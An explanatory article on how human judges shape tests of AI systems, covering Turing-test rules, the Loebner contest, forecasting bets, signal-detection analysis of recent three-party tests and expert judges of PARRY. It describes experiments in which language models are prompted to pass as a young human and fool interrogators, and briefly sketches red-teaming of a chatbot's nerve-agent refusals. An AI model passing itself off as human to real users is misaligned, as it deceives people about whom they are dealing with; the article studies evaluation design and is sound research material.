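# Human judges in evaluations of AI systems: expertise, adversarial questioning and knowledge of the test

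## What does a human judge do in a test of an AI system, and what must the designer decide?

In most tests of AI systems, the system answers a fixed set of questions and a program counts the correct answers. In a smaller group of tests, a person talks to the system, and the result depends on that person's judgement or ingenuity. The oldest of these is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 under the name "imitation game". In it, a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether the partner is a human or a computer. A newer one is red-teaming, in which people try to get an AI system to do things it should refuse.

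The score in such a test depends on both the system and the human judge, so nobody can interpret it without knowing something about the judge. A program that fools a passer-by for two minutes may fail at once with a programmer who recognises its usual responses, and a chatbot that withstands a dozen amateurs may fail against one practised attacker.

### Imitation tests and red-team evaluations

An imitation test needs a judge, who gives the verdict, and at least one witness, the hidden party whom the judge must identify. A judge who also asks the questions is called an interrogator. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and then answers "human" or "machine". The online game Human or Not roughly followed this design. Members of the public chatted briefly with either a stranger or a language model (the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots) and then guessed which it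 was. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) point out a weakness of the game, which is that the humans in a chat were both judges and witnesses, so nobody's only job was to identify the other party.

In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and says which is the human. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with a five-minute limit and interrogators and human witnesses who had no special knowledge of AI. They found that current systems could pass. The usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. A perfect imitation would have a win rate of 50%.

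The interrogator in a three-party test knows that exactly one witness is a machine, so a single comparison settles both identities. In a two-party test, the organiser sets the base rate, meaning the share of witnesses who are machines, and the interrogator may not know it. A trusting interrogator can call every witness human, and a suspicious one can make repeated false accusations, which are verdicts of "machine" on human witnesses. Warwick and Shah, who organised public Turing tests in Britain, report in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015) that the three-party test is harder for machines, even though the interrogator has on average only half as long with each witness. They attribute this to the direct comparison.

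A displaced judge reads the transcript of someone else's conversation and asks no questions. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes an early case from 1972, in which psychiatrists read transcripts of dialogues with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that simulated paranoia. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the simulated patient.

A red-team evaluation divides the work differently. Suppose a company has trained a chatbot to refuse questions about making nerve agents. Before releasing it, the company hires twenty people, called red-teamers, gives each of them ten such questions and a week, and pays for every full answer they extract. A grader then decides whether each reply counts as a full answer, since it may contain only textbook chemistry, or may sound like a recipe but be wrong. The grader may be a chemist or another program.

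So an interrogator both probes and decides, while in red-teaming different parties usually do these two jobs. Red-teamers also know that they are talking to a machine, so they cannot mistake a human for one. In both tests, a result that favours the system is ambiguous. If the interrogator picks wrongly or the red-teamer finds nothing, either the system was good or the person was not good enough, and a single failure is not enough to tell which.

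### What the designer decides

The designer of such a test must first choose the judges. An expert judge has special knowledge relevant to the task and a lay judge does not, so the designer must also decide which knowledge is relevant. An expert in how language models fail, in human psychology or in chemistry may be a layperson in the other two. PARRY's judges, for example, were experts on paranoia, but nothing suggests that they were also experts on computer programs.

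The designer must also decide what judges should try to do. A judge can hold an ordinary conversation and form an impression at the end, or use adversarial questioning, choosing every question to expose the machine. A red-teamer's job is adversarial, but attacking a safeguard still differs from using a system as a careless customer might.

The designer also decides how much the judge knows. An aware judge has heard that an AI may be present, while an unaware judge has not, like someone who chats with a stranger on a dating site and does not suspect an AI. Aware judges may also know the base rate or what sort of program to expect. Too much knowledge ruins the test. Warwick and Shah complain about people who go online to chat with a program they already know to be a program, then declare that it is obviously one. In red-teaming, the designer must decide how much to tell the red-teamer about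 the safeguards.

The fourth choice is how long the test lasts, which affects how much the other three matter. Knowing a machine's weak points doesn't help a judge who runs out of time before testing them. In Human or Not, each chat lasted two minutes and each participant sent four or five messages. According to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), this is too short to expose failures of long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. A longer chat may not help a judge who doesn't know about the test, because that judge has no reason to spend the extra time checking.

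### Turing's own rules

Turing specified the judge's expertise in the first version of his imitation game, which used chess instead of conversation. He described it in a 1948 report that Proudfoot quotes at length in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. The judge, C, exchanges chess moves with an opponent in another room, who is either a human player, A, or a "paper machine", a chess program that an operator carries out by hand with pencil and paper. C may find it hard to tell which. Turing specified that A and C should be "rather poor chess players", since a strong player would probably spot the program's mechanical habits. A recent analysis, *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026), treats the role of the human judge as one of the game's basic design concepts.

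Two years later, Turing (1950) described the famous version in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. It begins with a parlour game for a man, a woman and an interrogator of either sex, who questions the other two by teleprinter and must decide which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong identification and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper, takes this comparison to be the scoring rule. If he is right, Turing's rule partly corrects for gullible interrogators, which most later rules do not. The same sort of interrogator plays both games, so a gullible one makes more mistakes in both, and the machine gets less credit for the gullibility.

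Later writers have mostly preferred a numerical threshold for passing. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He listed this prediction among his beliefs and conjectures. Warwick and Shah accept that it reads like a prediction but argue that it amounts to a rule, because it is the only place where Turing gave any parameters. On their reading, a machine passes if interrogators fail to identify it at least 30 per cent of the time.

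Even with the number fixed, the designer must decide how to apply the other terms. Five minutes could be the time for each witness or the total for both, about two and a half minutes each. The "right identification" could mean identifying the machine, or identifying both the machine and the human. Warwick and Shah let their judges answer "unsure", and counted "unsure" about a machine as a failure to identify it. A sceptic could just as well have counted it as half a success or excluded it, and a score near 30 per cent might then no longer pass.

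Turing said more in a BBC radio discussion, which the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/6* dates to 14 and 23 January 1952. The lone interrogator has gone. According to the summary of the published transcript, Turing and Braithwaite (1952), in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a jury judges "quite a number of times", and sometimes its members really are dealing with a man. This is a two-party test with an unstated base rate. To pass, the machine must take in a "considerable proportion" of the jury, and Turing attached no figure to that. The script also settles who the jurors are: they "should not be expert about machines". (Jones and Bergen's remark in 2025 that Turing never said whether participants should be laypeople or experts is fair to the 1950 paper but overlooks the broadcast.)

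Turing did not explain the exclusion in that sentence. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, suggests that having an ordinary person try to pick out the machine was part of a half-serious challenge to critics who were confident of human superiority. Gonçalves also notes that the exclusion made the test somewhat easier for the machine. But the jurors could still ask "anything", as Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, and the machine could use all sorts of tricks in reply. Turing thought it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. In his 1950 paper he had predicted fifty years, and the difference makes more sense if "average interrogator, five minutes" was a deliberately modest bar.

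### The Loebner contest

Almost forty years passed before anyone staged the test as a public competition. Hugh Loebner, a maker of theatre equipment, offered a prize, and a committee led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett spent nearly two years on the rules for the first contest, held in Boston in November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, wrote a hostile account of the contest that is also the most useful one.

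The committee found its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, then interviewed applicants and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". It knew that no program of the time could pass a real Turing test, so it also restricted the conversations. Each terminal had one topic, and judges had to keep to it. The committee also banned adversarial questioning, telling judges to respond naturally, as they would with another person, and to use no "trickery or guile". Referees tried to make the ban precise by asking whether you might say the same thing to a stranger next to you on an aeroplane. By this criterion, a judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket was a trick.

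Shieber describes how these rules helped a clever entrant. Joseph Weintraub's program had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, which is more a style than a subject, so nonsensical replies fit the topic. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how a judge could have unmasked the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested repeating a question several times, but the rules prohibited both. The program won the $1,500 prize, and five of the ten judges had classed it as human.

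What the judges knew also affected their verdicts. The organisers had told them that at least two of the witnesses were human and at least two were programs. Computer trouble then removed two of the four planned humans, leaving two humans and six programs, and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Because only two humans remained, a judge who mistook one for a program and followed the instructions had to mistake a program for a human as well. Shieber thinks this may account for one or two of the eight cases in which a judge took a program for a person, but it cannot account for most of them. Cynthia Clay, a human witness who talked about Shakespeare, was mistaken for a program three times by Shieber's count, at least once because the judge thought no human could know that much about Shakespeare.

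By the third contest, at the end of 1993, the panel had changed to eight members of the press, according to Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1993), whose editor was one of them. Each judge had two conversations with every terminal, one of ten minutes and one of eight. The conversations were still on set topics, and referees still patrolled the room. Humans were behind five of the eight terminals. Five of the eight judges mistook one of those humans, who was arguing about abortion, for a program.

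Recent papers sometimes describe the Loebner judges as experts, and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* refers to a "panel of human expert judges". That description is wrong for 1991, when the committee screened out people with computing expertise. For 1993, "expert" would have to mean expert in journalism. The description fits better in 2008, when the judges included an Oxford philosophy professor and some of the professor's students, though expertise in philosophy may not help anyone recognise a program. The contest ran until the end of the 2010s under changing organisers, and the kind of judge varied, so a comparison between a new result and "the Loebner standard" needs to specify the year.

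### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil (2002) published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*, and they are far more exact than any Turing gave.

A committee of three runs the test, with one member for each side and a third whom both accept as neutral. The committee picks three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges do not know, personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and the three humans by text message for two hours each, or eight hours in total. All four candidates may lie about themselves. The rules neither require nor forbid judges to know about AI, and the committee chooses them using its "best judgment". Because Kapor's representative is on the committee, the judges would presumably not be naive.

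The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must declare it human. And when each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans. The second condition is the tighter one, as a little arithmetic shows. Take a perfect imitation, and judges who know that one candidate in four is a machine, name one, and can only guess which. A given judge accuses the computer one time in four. The chance that at least two of the three judges accuse somebody else is then

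3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) + (3/4)³ = 27/32,

or 84 per cent. For the ranking, the computer has to finish level with or above two of three humans from whom nobody can tell it apart. Its odds are better than even, because ties count in its favour, but well short of certainty. Even a flawless machine could therefore fail a trial through bad luck. The rules call for at least three trials in a session, which ought to help, but they never state how the results of the trials combine.

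Kurzweil has not claimed an early win in his bet. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, passed the 30 per cent threshold in Warwick and Shah's event at the Royal Society. Kurzweil stood to gain from a pass, but he judged the program inadequate and posted a transcript. *How hard should the Turing test be?* points out that Goostman passed a different test from the one in the bet.

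### The long, informed, adversarial test

Matthew Barnett wrote what are probably the strictest published requirements for judges in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question on Metaculus, a site where people forecast whether or when events will happen. The requirements depend on the definitions of "long", "informed" and "adversarial".

Barnett defines a test as long if the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if every judge and human witness has an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and how it fails. It is adversarial if the judges make a good-faith effort to unmask the AI and the human witnesses make a good-faith effort to show that they are human. These definitions settle all three choices about judges in the way that makes the test harder for the AI. The requirements for witnesses also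 matter, because a human who knows how AI systems fail can respond in ways an AI would not.

The pass rule is more forgiving than the rest. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20 per cent of the human witnesses. Barnett's illustration has five human witnesses, so the AI passes if at least half the judges name one of the humans as their best guess for the impostor. Pure guessing would find the AI one time in six, so the judges could identify it half the time, three times the rate expected by chance, and it would still pass. With a single human witness the rule is much stricter, because at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than that person. A perfect imitation would manage that only about half the time. The difficulty of the test therefore depends heavily on the number of human witnesses, which the definitions leave open.

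"Long" is also open to interpretation. Kurzweil's rules give every judge two hours with every candidate. Barnett's require two consecutive hours of communication with "judges", which several judges taking ten minutes each in turn might technically satisfy. The site's administrators can reject a badly designed test, so the loophole may not matter in practice.

In October 2025 the median forecast for a pass of this test was 10 May 2029, with a quarter of the probability before November 2026 and a quarter after October 2033. The Metaculus forecast that February had been December 2028. A companion question on the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, stood at 85 per cent. The forecast for Barnett's own test put the chance of a pass before 2030 between a half and three quarters, so forecasters seem to have thought it the harder of the two, though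 different people answered the two questions, which weakens the comparison. Both questions were still open, and no one had documented a pass under either set of rules. The forecasts also predate the systems of 2026.

### The rules side by side

| Rules | Judges | Questioning | What the judges know | Time | To pass or win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | "Average" interrogators | Any question | One of two witnesses is a machine | Five minutes | No fixed mark; a forecast of at most 70 per cent right |
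| Turing, 1952 | A jury, not expert about machines | "Anything" | The witness is sometimes a man | Not stated | Take in a "considerable proportion" of the jury |
| Loebner, 1991 | Ten members of the public without computing expertise | One topic, no "trickery or guile" | At least two humans and two programs | About seven minutes per witness | Best average rank |
| Kurzweil–Kapor, 2002 | Three people of the committee's choosing | Open | Left to the committee | Two hours per candidate | Fool two of three judges, and rank level with or above two of three humans |
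| Barnett, 2022 | Experts on current AI and its failures | Adversarial | An AI is among the witnesses | At least two hours | Half the judges rate it above a fifth of the humans |

The judge knows about the test under every set of rules in the table, so a result under any of them is weak evidence about someone who encounters a machine without warning.

The table also shows the problem with applying a pass mark without considering who the judges are. Weintraub's program fooled half the panel in 1991, which is a comfortable pass by the 30 per cent reading of Turing's forecast, nine years early. Yet by Shieber's account, anyone familiar with the chatbots of the 1960s could easily spot the program's tricks. Weintraub advertised it as the first program to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened a lawsuit on the committee's behalf.

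In the 1948 report that introduced the chess game, Turing attributed our impression that something is intelligent as much to "our own state of mind and training" as to the thing itself, in a passage Proudfoot quotes. One observer might think a machine intelligent and another not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Whether a machine is indistinguishable from a human also depends on the judge. Weintraub's program was indistinguishable from a human to five members of the public who had seven minutes and were not allowed to ask trick questions, but computer experts of the same year could readily tell it apart.

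## How can a judge's skill be told apart from the machine's performance?

Psychologists have a method for measuring how well a judge tells two kinds of thing apart. They have used it to study doctors looking for tumours on X-rays, among others, and it also suits imitation tests fairly well. The best data for trying it come from the University of California San Diego.

### The San Diego test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) give the full account of an experiment they released as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of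 only eight messages.

Two of the AI witnesses, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, each played with two different prompts. The shorter prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background such as recent news. The longer one, the persona prompt, also told it to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played with only the short prompt. The last witness was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that builds replies by matching patterns and substituting keywords.

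With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent. Without it, they won 36 and 38 per cent. ELIZA won 23 per cent and GPT-4o won 21 per cent. A replication with fifteen-minute games gave a similar pattern.

### Why a 50 per cent win rate is ambiguous

A perfect imitation of a human would win 50 per cent of the time, but so would any machine, however bad, if the interrogators guessed at random. Undergraduates playing for course credit have some reason to hurry. Claims that a machine has passed usually rest on the absence of a detectable difference between it and a human, and careless judges are very likely to miss a difference that exists.

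Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check whether interrogators were just guessing. If they had guessed in every game, ELIZA would have won about half, but it won only 23 per cent. That result still allows for a lot of guessing. If interrogators guess in a share g of games, guessing alone gives ELIZA g/2 of all games, so g can be at most 46 per cent. But guesses pull a win rate towards 50 per cent, so they can't have produced GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. If 46 per cent of the GPT-4.5 games were guesses too, it must have won about 93 per cent of the rest.

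The true share of guesses was probably lower, because some interrogators had reasons for choosing ELIZA as the human. One wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude". These interrogators were paying attention but had the wrong idea of what an AI is like.

ELIZA is a crude check, though, because judges who can tell a 1960s program from a person may still miss the subtler faults of a modern one. The short-prompt versions of GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 make a better check, since interrogators as a whole noticed the difference a few lines of instructions made. Neither is a good test of individuals, because each interrogator played one control game, against either ELIZA or GPT-4o, and one wrong pick is not enough to show that someone was careless.

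### Sensitivity and criterion

In a two-party test, the score also depends on whether the judge leans towards trust or suspicion, which is a separate matter from skill.

Signal detection theory, the psychologists' method, starts from a simple picture. Every conversation leaves the judge with an impression somewhere on a scale from human-like to machine-like. Conversations with machines land higher on the scale on average, but the two sets overlap. The judge sets a cut-off and says "machine" whenever the impression exceeds it. Lowering the cut-off catches more machines and also produces more false accusations. Let H be the share of machines that the judge calls machines, and F the share of humans that the judge calls machines. Then

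d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the judge's average impressions of a machine and of a human. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to the judge's cut-off. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to say "machine".

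A suspicious judge might catch 80 per cent of machines but also mistake 50 per cent of humans for machines, while a trusting judge catches 60 per cent and mistakes 30 per cent. The suspicious judge has d′ = 0.84 and c = −0.42, and the trusting judge has d′ = 0.78 and c = +0.14. They are almost equally skilled and differ mainly in how readily they call someone a machine.

Suppose a suspicious judge correctly identifies 80 per cent of machines and 50 per cent of humans, while a trusting judge correctly identifies 60 per cent of machines and 70 per cent of humans. If half the witnesses are machines, both judges are right 65 per cent of the time. If only one in ten is a machine, the suspicious judge is right 53 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) and the trusting judge 69 per cent. If nine in ten are machines, the figures are 77 and 61 per cent. The organiser can therefore make either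 judge look better by changing the proportion of machines. In the one-in-ten test, someone who ignored the conversations and always answered "human" would be right 90 per cent of the time, more often than either judge. The suspicious judge would label 53 of every 100 witnesses in that test as machines, and 45 of those 53 would be human.

Equal accuracy can also hide a difference in skill. Georgeson, in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of course notes for psychology students, imagines doctors who are right about 80 per cent of X-rays with tumours and 80 per cent of those without, and a computer program that is right about 98 per cent of those with tumours and 62 per cent of those without. Both average 80 per cent, but the doctors have a d′ of 1.68 and the program has 2.36. The program is better at telling the X-rays apart, but its bias towards reporting tumours lowers its accuracy.

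Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, report rates that can be used in the formulas. They placed AI agents in three-person online teams without telling the participants, and afterwards asked 786 people whether each of their two teammates was human or AI. Participants judged 31.7 per cent of the AI teammates and 27.6 per cent of the human ones to be AI. That gives a d′ of 0.117, with a confidence interval that just includes zero.

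Yan and colleagues understate the judges' leaning towards "human" when they call it slight. They rely on an older measure, β, which was 1.065 where 1 is neutral. In the standard model β equals e to the power c × d′, so when sensitivity is near zero β is close to 1 whatever the judges' leaning. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, mention β's dependence on d′ as one reason that many researchers prefer c. The same rates give c = +0.54, a stronger lean than that of the suspicious judge above, in the other direction. Some of this lean comes from the 16 per cent of verdicts that were "not sure", which count here as not accusing anyone, but without them c is still about +0.37. Raw accuracy would have been a poor guide, because 54 per cent of the definite verdicts were right and answering "human" every time would have scored 56 per cent.

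### When sensitivity is negative

In a three-party test the interrogator has two impressions to compare and picks the witness who seems less machine-like. A general leaning towards "human" no longer matters, because one witness has to get each label. If each impression has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 and an average of d′. The interrogator is right whenever the difference is above zero, so

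accuracy = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns standard deviations back into a share. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 would be right 76 per cent of the time in this test and 69 per cent of the time in a two-party test with equal numbers of humans and machines. That may be part of the reason Warwick and Shah found the three-party version harder for machines.

The interrogators' accuracy is 100 per cent minus the machine's win rate, so the formula turns the San Diego win rates into sensitivities:

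| AI witness | Games | Win rate, all | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | d′, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 254 | 73% | 69% | 76% | −0.9 |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 247 | 56% | 45% | 65% | −0.2 |
| LLaMa-3.1, short prompt | 123 | 38% | 26% | 47% | +0.4 |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 141 | 36% | 28% | 42% | +0.5 |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 18% | 27% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 125 | 21% | 17% | 25% | +1.1 |

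Negative sensitivity values look odd, since a judge can hardly have less than no ability to tell two things apart. Stanislaw and Todorov list two ordinary causes, chance and judges who press the wrong button. Neither explains the result for GPT-4.5, which won 185 of 254 games, far too many for chance, against interrogators who had no trouble with the buttons when they faced ELIZA. A bias towards answering "human" can't explain it either. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread*, a study of language models as judges, that a bias only moves the cut-off, so sensitivity below chance means that the judge has the evidence in the wrong order.

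So the interrogators did perceive a difference between GPT-4.5 and real people, but they usually took the machine for the human. If they had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen argue that interrogators compare each witness with their own picture of a human and of an AI, and that the persona fitted the picture of a human better than actual strangers did. They accept that a machine significantly different from people has, in one sense, failed a test of indistinguishability. But they reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so some real witnesses would beat others in the same way.

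The measurement also depends on the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

LLaMa-3.1's −0.2 is less informative than it looks. With the persona prompt it won 45 per cent of its games against students and 65 per cent against Prolific workers, which correspond to d′ values of about +0.2 and −0.5. A near-zero average can come from one group reading a witness slightly the right way and another reading the same witness the wrong way. (The students may have done better because they could ask about campus life, according to the university's own summary, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.)

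The exact d′ values, unlike the accuracies, also depend on the assumption that judges' impressions of humans and of machines vary equally. This is doubtful when the machine plays the same character every time and the humans are 284 different people.

### Were the cues missing, or did the judges miss them?

Even if judges score a d′ of exactly zero and checks show that they were trying, another judge might have been able to tell the witnesses apart. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) address this with a model of the judge's decision that separates encoding (how much information about the author a text contains) from readout (how well a judge uses that information).

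Zhao and colleagues collected short answers to questions about stories involving irony or deception, written by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-5. All the answers were correct, so judges couldn't rely on mistakes of reasoning. Each of 3,824 people then saw one human answer and one AI answer to the same question. Half were asked to identify the human's answer and half the AI's. The paper calls these people interrogators, but they were displaced judges. To measure encoding, the researchers trained a statistical model to identify the author from twelve features, including length, typing errors and punctuation. It was right about 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5.

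The human judges did much worse. Their d′ was 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5 when they looked for the AI's answer, and 1.10 and 0.27 when they looked for the human's. Zhao and colleagues calculated these without the √2 in Georgeson's formula for forced choices, so the figures are comparable with the table above only after dividing by 1.41. The GPT-5 figures then become about 0.5 and 0.2.

To see why people got worse, the researchers trained a second set of models to predict the judges' choices from the same features. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer than people's, and judges correctly took length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not distinctive in length, but judges kept using length as a cue and made little use of the punctuation and typing errors that would have helped. So some of the fall in d′ came from better imitation and some from judges relying on outdated cues. GPT-5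 as a judge scored about 2 on the same uncorrected scale, so the texts still contained plenty of usable information.

This model builds on d′ and c, and it is better at diagnosing a low score. It also reveals a problem for the simple picture. Finding the human in a pair is logically the same task as finding the AI, so sensitivity should be equal in both, but for human judges it wasn't. Whether people are asked to find the human or the AI seems to change which evidence they look at.

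The model is harder to apply to a live interrogator. Zhao and colleagues could measure the information in a text because the text was fixed before anyone judged it. In a conversation, the cues depend on the questions, and part of a good interrogator's skill is getting the machine to produce cues. The judge therefore partly determines both the encoding and the readout.

A version of the method still works on finished transcripts. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested whether programs could pick the human in 557 pairs of dialogues from the San Diego test. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a language model with no special training for the task, was right 78 per cent of the time, and the human judges 55 per cent. When the machine had the persona prompt, Claude fell to 59 per cent and the humans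 to 40, but GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same. Claude also identified ELIZA every time, so the human judges who got ELIZA wrong missed evidence that was in the transcripts.

Jones and Bergen write that a machine with a 50 per cent pass rate in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human. Hager and colleagues' results suggest the narrower claim that it is indistinguishable to those interrogators in the few minutes they had. Hager and colleagues caution that the best programs were released after the models they judged and may have been trained on similar text. This affects how much skill the programs can be credited with, but it matters much less for whether the transcripts contained cues, which they evidently did.

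### How many games, and how many judges?

Suppose a designer wants to know whether one group of judges is better than another, say 60 per cent accurate against 50. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385 games.

This calculation treats every game as independent, but games by the same judge aren't. A judge who thinks that all AIs are polite, for example, will make the same mistake repeatedly. To correct for this, the designer has to multiply the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per judge and ρ is the correlation between verdicts by the same judge. With four games per judge and a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess at a plausible value, the factor is 1.3, so each group needs about 500 games instead of 385, from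 125 judges.

Having the same judges play more games soon stops helping much. If the correlation between outcomes of the same judge's games is 0.1, a hundred games from that judge provide about as much information as nine independent games, and playing more can never raise that above ten.

In the San Diego design, each interrogator met the persona version of GPT-4.5 only once, so repeated verdicts from the same judge don't distort its win rate. They do matter when researchers pool all four games to compare students with Prolific workers or to study what makes a good judge. The exit survey found nothing that predicted accuracy in both groups. The human witnesses also played four games each, and one who writes in a stiff, formal style could lose several of them.

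Sample size also limits what can be concluded from a pass. With students as judges, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona prompt won 49 of 108 games, which Jones and Bergen count as not significantly below chance. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 55 per cent, so the students' true accuracy could have been as high as 64 per cent. A designer who wants to claim that judges can't tell the machine from a human should decide beforehand how small a difference from chance counts as none. Estimating a win rate to within five points either way takes about 385 independent games.

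Measuring one person's skill is harder still. Showing that a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time isn't guessing would take about 194 games, or sixteen hours of five-minute conversations. Yan and colleagues calculated a separate d′ for every participant and, because the values clustered around zero, concluded that detection was uniformly poor. But each participant had made only two judgements, and many had judged two humans or two AIs, which doesn't show how well they can tell one from the other, so the group could easily have included good detectors. Yan and colleagues did widen the margins of error in their models of what drove the verdicts, to allow for repeated judgements and shared conversations.

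A panel of three judges, like the one in the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, is at the other extreme. Take a machine that fools each judge 30 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that it fools at least two of the three is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

If a machine fools each judge 30 per cent of the time and the judges err independently, it will fool at least two of three judges in 21.6 per cent of sessions. A machine that fools each judge half the time will do so in half of sessions, so a single success is only 2.3 times as likely from the better machine. With nine judges and a simple majority, the weaker machine's chance falls to about 10 per cent. Judges who share the same ideas about how an AI behaves will tend to make the same mistakes, and if all three always agreed, the weaker machine's chance would rise from 21.6 to 30 per cent. Longer sessions may make each judge more accurate.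 But if verdicts from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, repeating the sessions with the same three people would yield the equivalent of at most thirty independent verdicts, which leaves a margin of error of about eighteen percentage points either way.

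## Are expert judges better at recognising machines?

A judge in an imitation test can be an expert in at least four ways. Some judges have technical knowledge of AI, such as people who train language models. Others are heavy users who have read thousands of chatbot replies but may not know how the software works. A judge may also know the subject or role that the machine imitates, like a psychiatrist questioning a simulated patient, or share a background with the human witness, such as a university, a language or a long friendship. Training in detection deliberately develops one of these kinds of expertise, usually the familiarity with chatbot replies that heavy users gain from everyday use.

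### Psychiatrists and computer scientists against PARRY

The PARRY experiments compared two kinds of experts directly. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972), eight psychiatrists each interviewed a paranoid patient and the PARRY program by teletype, without knowing that a program was involved. Colby and Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 psychiatrists picked at random from professional directories, and asked which interview was with the computer. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. To address the possible objection that psychiatrists know nothing about computers, Colby and Hilf sent the same pairs to 100 random members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

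Experts on the role judged correctly 51 per cent of the time, and experts on the technology 48 per cent. The difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for either group. Colby and Hilf didn't think PARRY was a perfect imitation. They suggested that the ideal judges would know both psychiatry and computer science and conduct the interviews themselves, and they expected PARRY to fail that test.

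In a follow-up, *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), Colby and Hilf built a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random. They sent transcripts to another 200 psychiatrists, and 34 of the 69 who replied identified the program, again no better than chance. Yet when psychiatrists in the same experiment rated the interviews on numerical scales, they gave the random program about 6 for thought disorder and 4.9 for bizarreness, compared with about 3 and 2.4 for real patients.

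The psychiatrists noticed the nonsense but still couldn't tell which patient was the machine, probably because their training had taught them that disturbed patients also talk bizarrely. A computer scientist might have read the same replies as a broken program, but Colby and Hilf didn't send the random version to computer scientists.

### Self-rated knowledge

The modern evidence on technical knowledge comes mostly from surveys attached to the San Diego tests. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen recruited 500 Prolific workers for a two-party test, and about 400 of them interrogated one witness each. Jones and Bergen had predicted that people who said they knew more about language models would do better. Those people did no better, and neither did frequent chatbot users. Older interrogators did slightly worse.

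The three-party tests had similar results. Among Prolific workers, accuracy was related to gender, the number of games played and how intelligent they thought AI was, but none of these was related to accuracy among students. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, even people who do research with language models or talk to chatbots daily were about as accurate as other participants.

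In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), 50 people each read 50 transcripts from a two-party test. They were right 60 per cent of the time, and neither their self-rated knowledge of language models nor their experience with them predicted their accuracy.

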